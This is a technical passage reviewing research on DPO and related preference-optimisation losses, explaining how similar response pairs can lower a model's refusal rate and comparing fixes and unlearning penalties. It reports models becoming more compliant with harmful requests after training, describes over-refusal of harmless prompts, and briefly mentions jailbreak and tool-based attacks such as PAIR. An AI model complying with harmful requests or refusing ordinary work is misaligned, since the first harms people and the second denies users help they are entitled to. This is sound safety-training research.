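$$C\,\langle g^*, g^+ - g^- \rangle$$

and this can have either sign.

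Their experiment shows that probability can leak to other outputs even when the pair separates properly. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from the small Qwen model, chose five correct ones as preferred and five wrong ones as dispreferred, and left out the model's most likely output. DPO made the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, but it also raised the probability of the omitted output. The experiment used one arithmetic problem and a tiny model, so I would read it as an illustration rather than a measurement.

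### Why similar texts have large inner products

The inner product of two 100-token responses sums contributions from 10,000 pairs of tokens. Individual contributions can be small or negative even when the total is large and positive.

If a question asks about the mood of a tweet, the answers "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment" start with different words chosen in the same context. Yuan and colleagues analyse this situation for a model in which training changes only the final layer and the prediction is spread evenly over $M$ tokens. If $h$ is the vector of features entering that layer, the gradients of the two words' log-probabilities have an inner product of $-\lVert h \rVert^2 / M$, and each has a squared norm of $\lVert h \rVert^2 (M-1)/M$. With $M = 4$, these are −0.25 and 0.75 times $\lVert h \rVert^2$, so the log-probability of "Positive" rises by one unit and that of "Negative"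 falls by one. This cancellation occurs when a reward and a penalty act on the same prediction.

Both responses contain the word "sentiment", in slightly different contexts. Suppose the model gives it a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative", with a single alternative token making up the rest. The logit gradients are (0.1, −0.1) and (0.2, −0.2). Their squared norms are 0.02 and 0.08, and their inner product is now positive, at 0.04. So "sentiment" becomes less likely in both contexts, by 0.02 and 0.04 units. The penalty outweighs the reward because it acts on the less certain prediction, where the gradient is larger.

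The drop per word can be much bigger. If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the shared word in the preferred response falls by 0.16 units. Seven such words would more than cancel a gain of one unit on the contrasting word, so a longer shared ending lowers the probability of the preferred response further.

This calculation makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the shared word is more likely after the preferred word than after the dispreferred one. If the opposite is true, the shared ending makes both responses more likely. The second is that pushing a logit in one context moves the same logit equally in the other. In the example with 0.9 and 0.8, "sentiment" would become more likely in the preferred response if less than half of the push carried over.

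When two responses begin with the same words, the reward and the penalty cancel on those words. But their probabilities can still change, because the model uses the same parameters at every position, so updating the word where the responses differ also affects the words before it. For responses that differ only in their last token, Yuan and colleagues show that this side effect can be larger than the intended change, and that a long shared opening makes this more likely.

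### Tests on sentiment labels and summaries

To test the shared-words explanation, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an old and weak model, to label tweets as positive or negative. They ran SFT and then DPO, and varied the wording of the answers. The preferred response became more likely with one-word answers, less likely with "Positive sentiment", and less likely still with "Positive sentiment based on my judgement". The cosine similarity between the gradients for the preferred and dispreferred responses was negative for one-word answers and positive for the longer ones, and rose with the length of the shared ending.

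In answers of the form "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement", the gradients for the tokens "positive" and "negative" had a cosine similarity below zero. The gradients for identical tokens had much higher cosine similarities, close to 1 in some cases, as the derivation predicts.

For the answers with shared endings, the preferred response's probability fell even though the measured gradients satisfied the condition for it to rise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation is too loose. Another possible cause is training on the other pairs in the dataset. The equations describe a step on one pair, but a model trained on these tweets also takes steps that penalise "Positive sentiment" when the tweet is negative. The pushes from other pairs in Ren's explanation would have the same effect.

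The larger experiments used TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries. Yuan and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for one epoch with a range of losses, and measured log-probabilities on held-out pairs. Under DPO, both the preferred and dispreferred responses usually became less likely. In another TL;DR run, both became more likely while the margin grew. Yuan and colleagues also tracked DPO training with UltraFeedback and with other Llama and Gemma models of 3 to 9 billion parameters.

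The curves for the preferred and dispreferred responses tended to rise and fall together from step to step, even when their long-run trends separated. This is good evidence that the responses are coupled, but it doesn't show how often the harmful response in a safety pair would become more likely, because neither dataset consists of refusals and harmful answers.

### Changing the balance between reward and penalty

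DPO gives the reward and the penalty equal weight. Other losses give them different weights, $w^+$ and $w^-$, so that the step becomes $\eta(w^+ g^+ - w^- g^-)$. If the inner product is positive, the preferred response rises and the dispreferred one falls only when

$$\frac{\langle g^+, g^- \rangle}{\lVert g^+ \rVert^2} \;\le\; \frac{w^+}{w^-} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert g^- \rVert^2}{\langle g^+, g^- \rangle}$$

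*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the region where both conditions hold the disentanglement band. For squared norms of 4 and 9 with an inner product of 5, the ratio must lie between 1.25 and 1.8. If the norms are swapped, it must lie between 0.56 and 0.8. The next table gives the changes in the refusal and the harmful answer, in that order, with the penalty's weight fixed at 1.

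| Ratio $w^+/w^-$ | Squared norms 4 and 9 | Squared norms 9 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −2.2, −5.5 | +1.3, −0.5 |
| 1 (DPO) | −1, −4 | +4, +1 |
| 1.5 | +1, −1.5 | +8.5, +3.5 |
| 2 | +3, +1 | +13, +6 |

No fixed ratio of reward to penalty works for both pairs. Strengthening the reward keeps the refusal from becoming less likely in the first pair, but makes the harmful answer much more likely in the second. Even in the first pair, where the reward needs to be stronger, a ratio of 2 is too high.

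The usual fix is to add an SFT term for the preferred response, as in CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) and two older losses, RRHF and SLiC-HF. This adds a constant to the reward's weight, $w^+$, without changing the penalty's weight, $w^-$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the constant is 1, CPO weights the reward at least eleven times as heavily as the penalty, and the ratio increases as the margin grows. Late in training, CPO with these settings is nearly plain SFT.

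DPOP, a variant of DPO by Arka Pal and colleagues, adds an extra reward for the preferred response when that response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Otherwise, it behaves like DPO. The extra reward discourages the preferred response from falling below its reference probability, but it doesn't stop the dispreferred response from becoming more likely.

SimPO uses no reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens, so the ratio $w^+/w^-$ is the length of the dispreferred response divided by that of the preferred one. For a 20-token refusal preferred over a 400-token harmful answer, the ratio is 20. This weighting compensates for the larger gradient that a long response usually has. If the gradient norm grew in proportion to length, the ratio would be in the middle of the band, and if the norm grew more slowly, SimPO would overcorrect.

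A less common loss, SPPO (self-play preference optimisation), pulls the two log-probabilities towards separate distant targets, which makes the reward slightly stronger than the penalty. Yuan and colleagues found these trends on TL;DR:

| Loss | Change to the weights | Trend during training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Equal weights | Both responses fell |
| CPO, RRHF, SLiC-HF | Constant added to the reward | Preferred response rose |
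| DPOP | Extra reward below the floor | Preferred response rose |
| SimPO | Each weight divided by response length | Both fell, measured per token |
| SPPO | Slightly stronger reward | Preferred rose, dispreferred fell |

The trends mostly match the weights. But these runs measured log-probabilities on summaries, so they don't show whether any of the losses makes a model safer.

### Adjusting the weights for each pair

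Since the right ratio differs from pair to pair, an obvious idea is to compute it from the gradients. Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its own norm:

$$\frac{g^+}{\lVert g^+ \rVert} - \frac{g^-}{\lVert g^- \rVert}$$

This sets the ratio to $\lVert g^- \rVert / \lVert g^+ \rVert$, which always lies inside the band. The ratio is 1.5 in the example with squared norms of 4 and 9, and 0.67 with the norms reversed. To first order, a plain gradient step on the pair then cannot move either response in the wrong direction. The drawback is that the training program must compute the two gradients separately for every pair, while ordinary code computes only their weighted sum.

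Their other proposal reduces the inner product itself. A learned mask selects the tokens that distinguish the two responses, and the loss ignores the rest. In the sentiment data, the mask would ideally keep "positive" and "negative" and drop the shared words. They tested neither proposal. The mask looks less useful when a short refusal is paired with a long harmful answer, because the two may have few shared words to drop.

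Chen and colleagues tested a method of this type, reward calibration, which rescales the two gradients during training to bring the weights into the band. They report that it often keeps the preferred response's probability from falling, across several losses and model sizes, and that benchmark results improved in several settings. They also discuss losses that drop the margin and score each response separately, so that the weight on one doesn't depend on the other. Even then, the inner product still couples the responses, because the same parameters determine both probabilities.

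*SLIME* (2026) combines a reward for the preferred response, a token-level term for the dispreferred one, and a margin term. The margin term switches off beyond a fixed limit, so it then stops pushing the dispreferred response down.

Jian and colleagues propose a more elaborate method, Stable Preference Optimization. It keeps SFT running alongside DPO, with the model's main weights devoted to SFT and a small set of added weights to the preferences. It also penalises the model when the dispreferred gradient is larger than the preferred one:

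$$\max\big(0,\; \lVert g^- \rVert - \lVert g^+ \rVert\big)$$

They describe this term as a safeguard against making dispreferred responses more likely, but the formula doesn't provide one. By the cosine limits above, a larger preferred gradient guarantees that the preferred response rises, but removes the guarantee that the dispreferred response falls. A developer whose main worry is harmful text needs the second guarantee more.

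The method did well on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems:

| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 5.1% |
| SFT | 44.3% | 50.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 35.4% | 49.6% |
| SFT, then Stable Preference Optimization | 49.3% | 54.4% |

Plain DPO removed all of the benefit of SFT on the Qwen model. Stable Preference Optimization also won more comparisons on UltraFeedback than SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO. Some of its gain may come from the continued SFT rather than from the gradient term. These results cover only maths and general preference data, so they provide no evidence about refusals.

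### Balanced DPO on safety data

In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and tested them on safety data. They trained on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of response pairs. For harmful prompts, the preferred response was safe and the dispreferred one unsafe.

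Their method sets the weights from an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the tokens of a response. Write $I^+$ and $I^-$ for the estimates for the two responses. Balanced DPO multiplies their terms in the loss by

$$\lambda^+ = \frac{2\,(I^-)^\alpha}{(I^+)^\alpha + (I^-)^\alpha}, \qquad \lambda^- = \frac{2\,(I^+)^\alpha}{(I^+)^\alpha + (I^-)^\alpha}$$

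with $\alpha$ set to 1.5. The response with the higher mutual information gets the smaller weight. If $I^+$ is 0.6 and $I^-$ is 0.3, the reward has a weight of 0.52 and the penalty 1.48. A scaling factor then restores the overall strength of the DPO update.

For harmful prompts, Zhao and colleagues found that mutual information tended to be higher for the safe response than for the unsafe one. Balanced DPO therefore tends to weaken the reward for safe responses and strengthen the penalty on unsafe ones, whereas adding an SFT term does the opposite. The table compares the methods on GSM8K and on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests scored by the share of safe replies. Each cell lists results for Qwen2, Mistral and Vicuna, in that order.

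| Method | StrongREJECT (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 80.5 / 47.1 / 67.5 | 71.2 / 39.0 / 16.1 |
| DPO | 84.0 / 70.3 / 78.9 | 72.3 / 39.8 / 16.6 |
| CPO | 83.7 / 51.4 / 70.8 | 72.6 / 39.4 / 15.9 |
| SimPO | 78.9 / 61.1 / 73.6 | 71.4 / 31.4 / 16.2 |
| Balanced DPO | 92.0 / 73.5 / 85.6 | 72.7 / 38.7 / 16.5 |

Balanced DPO gave the safest replies on all three models and barely changed their maths scores. But it lowered Mistral's score on HHH, a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, from 94.6% to 90.5%, compared with 88.7% for plain DPO.

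CPO did badly on safety. On Mistral, it gained only 4 points on StrongREJECT, while DPO gained 23. Under PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a harmful request, CPO lowered Mistral's share of safe outcomes from 32% to 20%, while DPO raised it to 72%. The SFT term may have left the penalty too weak to make unsafe answers less likely, but this is a guess because Zhao and colleagues don't report the two log-probabilities separately. The SFT term may also have made the model more compliant in general, since half of the training prompts were harmless and the term rewards helpful answers to those.

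A separate experiment split the data at the median gap in mutual information and ran plain DPO on each half. The half with larger gaps produced larger margins in training but worse safety scores, by 1.3 points on StrongREJECT and 4 points on another set of harmful prompts for Mistral.

Whether balancing the weights explains the gains is less clear. On Qwen2, DPO scored 84.0% on StrongREJECT. Adding only the balanced weights raised this to 85.3%, only the scaling factor to 86.6%, and both to 92.0%. The scaling factor alone therefore helped more than the weights alone, and most of the improvement required both. Some of the smaller gains could also be due to chance. The PAIR test used 50 prompts, so the lead over plain DPO on Qwen2 (80% to 76%) is a difference of two prompts.

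The biggest gap in the tests is over-refusal. XSTest, one of the safety tests, contains both harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but Zhao and colleagues used only the harmful ones. The maths scores show that the model doesn't refuse everything, but a model can solve school maths problems and still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process.

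## When training a model to refuse makes it refuse less

Plain DPO made all three models safer in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but it can also make a model less safe. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solely to refuse harmful requests, but the share of requests it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Their explanation starts from what they call likelihood displacement, which Yuan and colleagues also observed. Training lowers the preference loss $L$, but it also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the dataset $D$.

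$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D} \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y^+ \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D} \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y^+ \mid x)$$

Displacement is benign if the lost probability goes to responses about as good as the preferred one, for example from "I can't help with that" to "I'm unable to help with that". It is catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse responses, such as "Sure, here's how". The DPO loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the two responses in the pair.

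### One prompt and one-word answers

Earlier papers had attributed displacement to large datasets, long responses, limited model capacity or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues therefore tried the simplest case they could, training on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt showed the model a statement and asked whether it would say such a thing. They first used a short SFT stage to teach the models to answer with words like "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Never". They then ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, with ten separate runs per pair of words, and discarded any run where the loss rose at any step.

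| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Fall in the preferred token's probability | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None listed |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | None listed |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None listed |
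| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two words had opposite meanings, the probability shifted to harmless variants of the preferred word, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, some of it shifted to words with a different or opposite meaning. The preferred token's probability also fell when Razin and colleagues skipped the SFT stage, and when they replaced DPO with IPO, a related loss with a fixed target margin.

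These falls are less dramatic than they look, because each is the largest drop between any two of the 100 steps and can start from a peak in the middle of training. According to the appendix, the preferred token in four of the six pairs was, on average, *more* likely after 100 steps than before training. Gemma's "No", for example, had gained 0.84. If you compare the start of the run with its end, those four cases don't meet the definition of displacement above.

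The catastrophic gains also came early. In OLMo, rewarding "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by 0.40 within five steps in all eight stable runs. By step 25, nearly all the probability had moved to lower-case "no", which is harmless. In Llama, "No", "Never" and "Maybe" were each among the top gainers in only one of five runs. So the main result, that training a model to prefer "No" can make it say "Yes", is reliable for OLMo but inconsistent for the two larger models. It still matters for safety training because a real run may stop after a few steps.

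### How "Yes" gains from a reward for "No"

A token's logit is the inner product of two vectors. One is the hidden vector $h$, which the network computes from the prompt and any text so far. The other is the token's output vector $W_z$, which is the same in every context. The softmax total cancels when we subtract one log-probability from another, so the gradient of the margin with respect to $h$ is just $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. A DPO step moves $h$ in that direction, and for any third token $z$,

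$$\Delta \log \pi(z) \approx \eta\,\big[\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-} \rangle + c\big]$$

where $\eta$ includes the DPO weight and $c$ is the same for all such tokens. The third tokens that do best are those whose output vectors point along the difference between the preferred and dispreferred ones. This direction can be quite unlike the preferred token's own vector.

Suppose four tokens have two-dimensional output vectors: No = (−1, 0), Never = (−2, 0), Yes = (1, 0) and Nope = (−1, 0.2). The difference No minus Never is (1, 0). Its inner product is +1 with Yes and −1 with Nope, so Yes gains relative to Nope, although Nope means the same as No, the word we rewarded.

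Suppose $h$ starts at (0, 0), so all the logits are zero and each token has a probability of 25%. The output vectors don't change on this first step, because their gradients are proportional to $h$. The table shows the probabilities after moving $h$ by a distance of 1, first for the pair No over Never and then for No over Yes.

| Token | Before | After preferring No to Never | After preferring No to Yes |
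|---|---|---|---|
| No | 25% | 10% | 21% |
| Never | 25% | 4% | 56% |
| Yes | 25% | 76% | 3% |
| Nope | 25% | 10% | 21% |

Both updates widen the margin and lower the probability of "No". The first is catastrophic because pushing the model away from "Never" moves it back towards "Yes", which becomes the dominant answer. The second pushes the model away from "Yes", and this is benign because the probability moves to "Never", which gains the most because it is further from "Yes" than "No" is.

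Razin and colleagues also derive when the preferred token itself falls. Its log-probability changes in proportion to

$$m - \big(1 - \pi(y^+) + \pi(y^-)\big)\langle W_{y^+}, W_{y^-}\rangle - \sum_{z \neq y^+,\,y^-} \pi(z)\,\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle$$

where $m$ collects terms that can't be negative, made up of the squared lengths of $h$ and of the two output vectors. The middle term is larger when the two tokens are more alike. In the toy case with No over Never, $m$ is 1.75, the middle term is 2 and the sum is zero, so "No" falls at a rate of 0.25.

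In the real models, Razin and colleagues split the difference vector into a part along the preferred token's vector and a part at right angles to it. The second part was longer for all six pairs. The most extreme case was Gemma with "No" and "Never", where the lengths were 0.16 and 3.14. The push was therefore mostly in other directions, but not necessarily towards tokens with the opposite meaning, and Gemma rarely moved towards "Yes" in practice.

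The preferred token can become less likely only if $h$ moves. Razin and colleagues prove that its probability never falls when $h$ stays fixed and training changes only the output vectors. Ren and Sutherland proved their result about the squeezing effect in that setting, so squeezing can't explain these falls when responses are one token long. It could still contribute when responses are longer.

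The theory treats every hidden vector as a parameter that training can move freely. In a real network, the hidden vectors for different texts depend on shared weights, so they move together. The theory also gives only the rate of change at one instant. In the OLMo runs, "Yes" became more likely for a few steps and then less likely, which the formula doesn't predict unless you recompute it as training goes on.

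### The CHES score

With longer responses, the hidden vectors at every position matter. Write $h^+_k$ for the vector from which the model predicts token $k$ of the preferred response, and $h^-_{k'}$ for the corresponding vector in the dispreferred one. The share of the inner product between the two responses' gradients that comes from the output vectors is

$$\sum_k \sum_{k'} \alpha_{k,k'} \,\langle h^+_k, h^-_{k'} \rangle$$

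Each coefficient $\alpha_{k,k'}$ is the inner product of two prediction errors, of the form $e_y - \pi$, and lies between −2 and 2. In the models and datasets they checked, Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive. They set all of them to 1, which leaves the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

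Here $H^+$ is the sum of the vectors $h^+_k$, and $H^-$ is the sum of the vectors $h^-_{k'}$. A high score means the preferred response's probability is likely to fall. The score uses the gradient entanglement condition but replaces the gradients with summed hidden vectors. This takes much less compute because it needs only one forward pass per response.

The shortcut loses information. In the sentiment example, the coefficient for the contrasting words "Positive" and "Negative" is negative, so a high similarity between their contexts helps the preferred response instead of hurting it, but the score treats them like any other pair of tokens.

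It is also very sensitive to length. Suppose that every hidden vector is (1, 0), and that a 20-token refusal is preferred to a 400-token harmful answer. The score is 20 × 400 − 20², or 7,600. Swap the lengths and it becomes 8,000 − 160,000, or −152,000, although the hidden vectors haven't changed. Real models behave a bit like this. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors of different responses were positive. Razin and colleagues therefore use a length-normalised version for the refusal data:

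$$\overline{\text{CHES}} = \frac{\langle H^+, H^- \rangle}{|y^+|\,|y^-|} - \frac{\lVert H^+ \rVert^2}{|y^+|^2}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. In the example this gives 1 − 1 = 0 for both orders. Without the correction, a filter would tend to discard short refusals paired with long harmful answers, which are probably the most useful pairs in a safety dataset.

To test the original score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, then took 512 pairs from the bottom, the top, and around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a separate model on each subset and measured the change in the preferred responses' log-probability. They did this for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, with three runs each, and repeated it on another dataset, AlpacaFarm.

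On UltraFeedback, the score perfectly ranked the subsets for all three models by how much the likelihood of the preferred responses fell. In the lowest-scoring subsets, that likelihood rose. The researchers also ranked the pairs by the similarity of the two final hidden vectors and by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other. An earlier paper had linked edit distance to displacement, but neither measure usefully predicted it. The preferred responses became more likely in almost every subset chosen by these two measures.

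That is a strong result for a score that needs no training, but neither rival measure was a simple comparison of lengths. High-scoring pairs tended to have a short preferred response and a long dispreferred one, so comparing lengths might have worked nearly as well.

### The refusal experiment

For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used 435 of the 450 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. They trained two models that already refused most such requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, following the original DPO recipe with on-policy pairs. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a separate reward model chose the preferred response, though choosing at random led to similar results.

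Because the models were already fairly safe, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. When asked to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama gave two nearly identical refusals, both ending with an offer to help with something else. DPO rewarded one and penalised the other, and after training the model wrote the email.

| Model | Refused before DPO | Refused after DPO | Change in log-probability of preferred responses |
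|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 |

These refusal rates were measured on the training prompts, so the models refused fewer of the same requests they had been trained to refuse. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

Each run consisted of only about a dozen updates, in a single pass through about 370 training prompts with a batch size of 32. The updates were large because Razin and colleagues chose the highest learning rate at which the loss still ended lower than it began, fifty times the rate in the one-word experiments. A lower rate might have done less damage, but a developer who monitored only the loss would have had no reason to choose one.

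The theory explains why the preferred refusals became less likely, but not why compliant answers took their place. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for how the likelihood of any other response changes, but it depends on coefficients whose signs they found hard to predict, and they leave the question open. The analogy with "No" and "Never" is only suggestive.

One of Razin and colleagues' follow-ups fits the analogy poorly. They trained the models only on pairs with two refusals, and then only on pairs with two compliant answers. Refusal rates dropped both times. If probability moves from the preferred response towards its opposite, training on the compliant pairs should have produced *more* refusals. Another possible explanation is that the refusals were fragile, so many kinds of large update would have pushed the models back towards complying. Razin and colleagues cite work in which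 SFT on harmless-looking data undid safety training. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

### Three remedies

Razin and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the collapse. They filtered the data, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. They added an SFT loss term for the preferred response. They also replaced the model's own responses with ones from SORRY-Bench, which various other models had written and humans had labelled, so that every pair contained a refusal and a compliant answer.

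| Training | Log-probability of preferred responses, Gemma | Same, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, by more than with the SFT term |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

All three worked. Filtering (second row) raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did, even though the preferred responses still became much less likely with filtering and became more likely with the SFT term. With filtering, this displacement was now harmless, presumably because the probability moved to other refusals. The log-probability of the preferred response is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will refuse, and developers have to sample responses and read them to find out.

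The filter chose sensible pairs, since those with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to score lower than those with two of the same kind. But 5% of the training set is only about 18 pairs, which fit into one batch. If that run also made one pass through the data, the model received one update instead of a dozen. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Either the similar pairs or the extra updates could explain that fall. Less training can explain a smaller drop in refusals but not a rise, so the filter probably did help. The comparison doesn't include a random 5% of the pairs, which would have been a useful control.

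The human-labelled run isn't a controlled comparison either, because its learning rate was one fifth of the plain DPO run's. Still, it complicates the usual advice to train on-policy. Off-policy pairs often contain text the model is unlikely to produce, which makes squeezing worse. But when a model already refuses most harmful requests, sampling from it mostly yields pairs of near-identical refusals, and in this experiment training on those pairs did more harm than training on responses from other models.

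The biggest gap is that Razin and colleagues counted only refusals of harmful requests, so their results don't show whether the remedies made the model safer or made it start refusing harmless requests too.

### Does displacement hold up elsewhere?

*DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO and found that the average log-probability of both preferred and dispreferred responses also fell on held-out test data. The models hadn't trained on those pairs, so the fall isn't just a side effect of repeated updates on the same text.

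Its causes are less settled. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews the proposed explanations and cautiously summarises Razin and colleagues' results as showing that similar pairs "might contribute more than others". Razin and colleagues also show that, for one-word answers, a pair from a different prompt can make the preferred token less likely in two cases. In the first, the other pair penalises that same token. In the second, the other pair involves neither of the first pair's tokens, but the first prompt makes its rewarded token more likely than its penalised one. Both results assume that the two prompts have similar hidden vectors, which was almost always true in their data.

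*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports something similar with full sentences. Training on one pair also raised the probability of responses close in meaning to the preferred one. With many pairs, the updates from one pair interfered with related responses in others. The paper suggests this "semantic spillover" as a possible cause of displacement, alongside the similarity of the two responses within a pair.

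*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that displacement needn't be a fault. It hypothesises that complex preferences, such as being both helpful and safe, are best satisfied by a wide range of responses. Learning them would flatten the model's distribution, and preferred responses would lose probability because they started near the peaks. This could explain some benign displacement. But Ren and Sutherland found that DPO made their models' predictions more peaked, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why a refusal would lose probability to a scam email.

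### Throwing similar pairs away, or using them differently

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that deleting similar pairs to avoid trouble in training wastes good data. They cite Xu and colleagues, who found that filtering out hard-to-distinguish pairs can make DPO work worse on tests of trustworthiness. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering by CHES score would help with general instruction following, and Xu and colleagues' study doesn't settle that question.

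Pang and colleagues sort pairs by a simpler measure, the difference between another language model's ratings of the two responses. When they trained on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, results got worse as this difference shrank. Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the pairs with a clear winner, then ordinary SFT on the preferred responses from the remaining 7,400 or so pairs. It beat plain DPO on three benchmarks of general helpfulness.

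This seems well suited to refusal training, although it wasn't tested there. If a model writes two acceptable refusals, SFT can reward the better one without penalising the other. However, a rating gap is not the same as a CHES score, because two answers with equal ratings can have completely different wording, and nearly identical answers can have very different ratings if one contains a factual error.

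### Refusal training with distinct pairs

Razin and colleagues advise using pairs whose responses clearly differ. They don't claim that DPO always undermines refusals, and several later projects have used it for refusal training without such a collapse. None of these projects repeated the SORRY-Bench experiment, so they test the advice and not the original finding.

*MCP Safety Training* (2025) covers attacks on models that use external tools through the Model Context Protocol. In these attacks, a harmful request looks innocent. After DPO on 4,410 pairs, most of the models refused more of the attacks, but the gains were modest. By the strictest measure, even the best DPO-trained model, Llama-3.1-8B, failed to refuse two thirds of them.

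*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes three failed attempts to teach the model to refuse using DPO. One attempt paired good refusals with harmful answers the model had actually given, so the two responses in each pair were very different. The training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model then complied with all four training prompts used to check it and refused none of 16 held-out prompts.

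For example, suppose the refusal starts with a log-probability of −60 and the harmful answer with −20, and training moves them to −58 and −28. The margin has grown by 10, so DPO's accuracy metric counts the pair as a success. But the model will still almost never write that refusal, and it can give many other harmful answers. If this is what went wrong, the fix is to use SFT to make refusals likely before DPO.

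*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes safety training for a model in Hausa, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger. After SFT on the project's "gold" data alone, the model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. DPO on pairs of a preferred refusal and a dispreferred compliant answer cut this to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test.

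This is the most encouraging of the three results, and the only one that includes refusals of harmless prompts. The paper attributes it to DPO widening the gap between refusing and complying, which could explain why the model kept refusing harmful prompts. But it isn't obvious why rewarding refusal and penalising compliance would make the model refuse fewer harmless ones.

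## Separating the reward for refusing from the penalty on harmful text

DPO gives the reward for refusing and the penalty on a harmful answer the same weight, so a developer can't strengthen one without strengthening the other. The developer can instead train on two separate losses. SFT already provides the loss for refusals. A loss for harmful answers is harder to design, and most work on it comes from machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular material, such as private data or hazardous knowledge, from a trained model.

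### A penalty with no floor

The simplest penalty is the SFT loss with its sign flipped:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \log \pi(y^- \mid x)$$

This method is called gradient ascent because it increases the loss that SFT decreases. The SFT loss can't go below zero, which it reaches when the model gives the response a probability of 1. Gradient ascent has no such stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability can keep falling without limit as the probability approaches zero.

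The penalty on harmful text doesn't weaken as that text becomes less likely, because it pushes hardest on tokens that already have almost no probability. Each step still affects other text that the model produces using the same parameters.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They took a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that had learned about all the authors and tried to make it forget up to 10% of them. Gradient ascent briefly brought the model closer to one that had never seen those authors, but then its general performance collapsed and it wrote gibberish. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, describe a smaller Llama model that answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always", an answer that got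 a perfect score on three standard measures of forgetting.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, measured the damage with inner products between the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the loss on text the model should keep. Under gradient ascent, the harm to retained text was about as large as the effect on the targeted text. They blame the first factor in

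$$\nabla \log \pi = \frac{1}{\pi} \nabla \pi$$

which grows without limit as a token becomes unlikely. This is a bit misleading, because $\nabla \pi$ contains a factor of $\pi$ that cancels it. With respect to the logits, the gradient $e_y - \pi$ is never longer than $\sqrt{2}$. The trouble is that it fails to shrink, not that it explodes.

### A penalty that fades

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is DPO with the preferred response deleted. Write $r$ for the harmful response's probability relative to the reference model, $\pi(y^- \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)$. The loss is

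$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\big(1 + r^\beta\big)$$

and it can't fall below zero. The derivative of $\log(1 + r^\beta)$ with respect to $\log r$ is $\beta r^\beta/(1 + r^\beta)$, so the $\beta$ cancels and the gradient is

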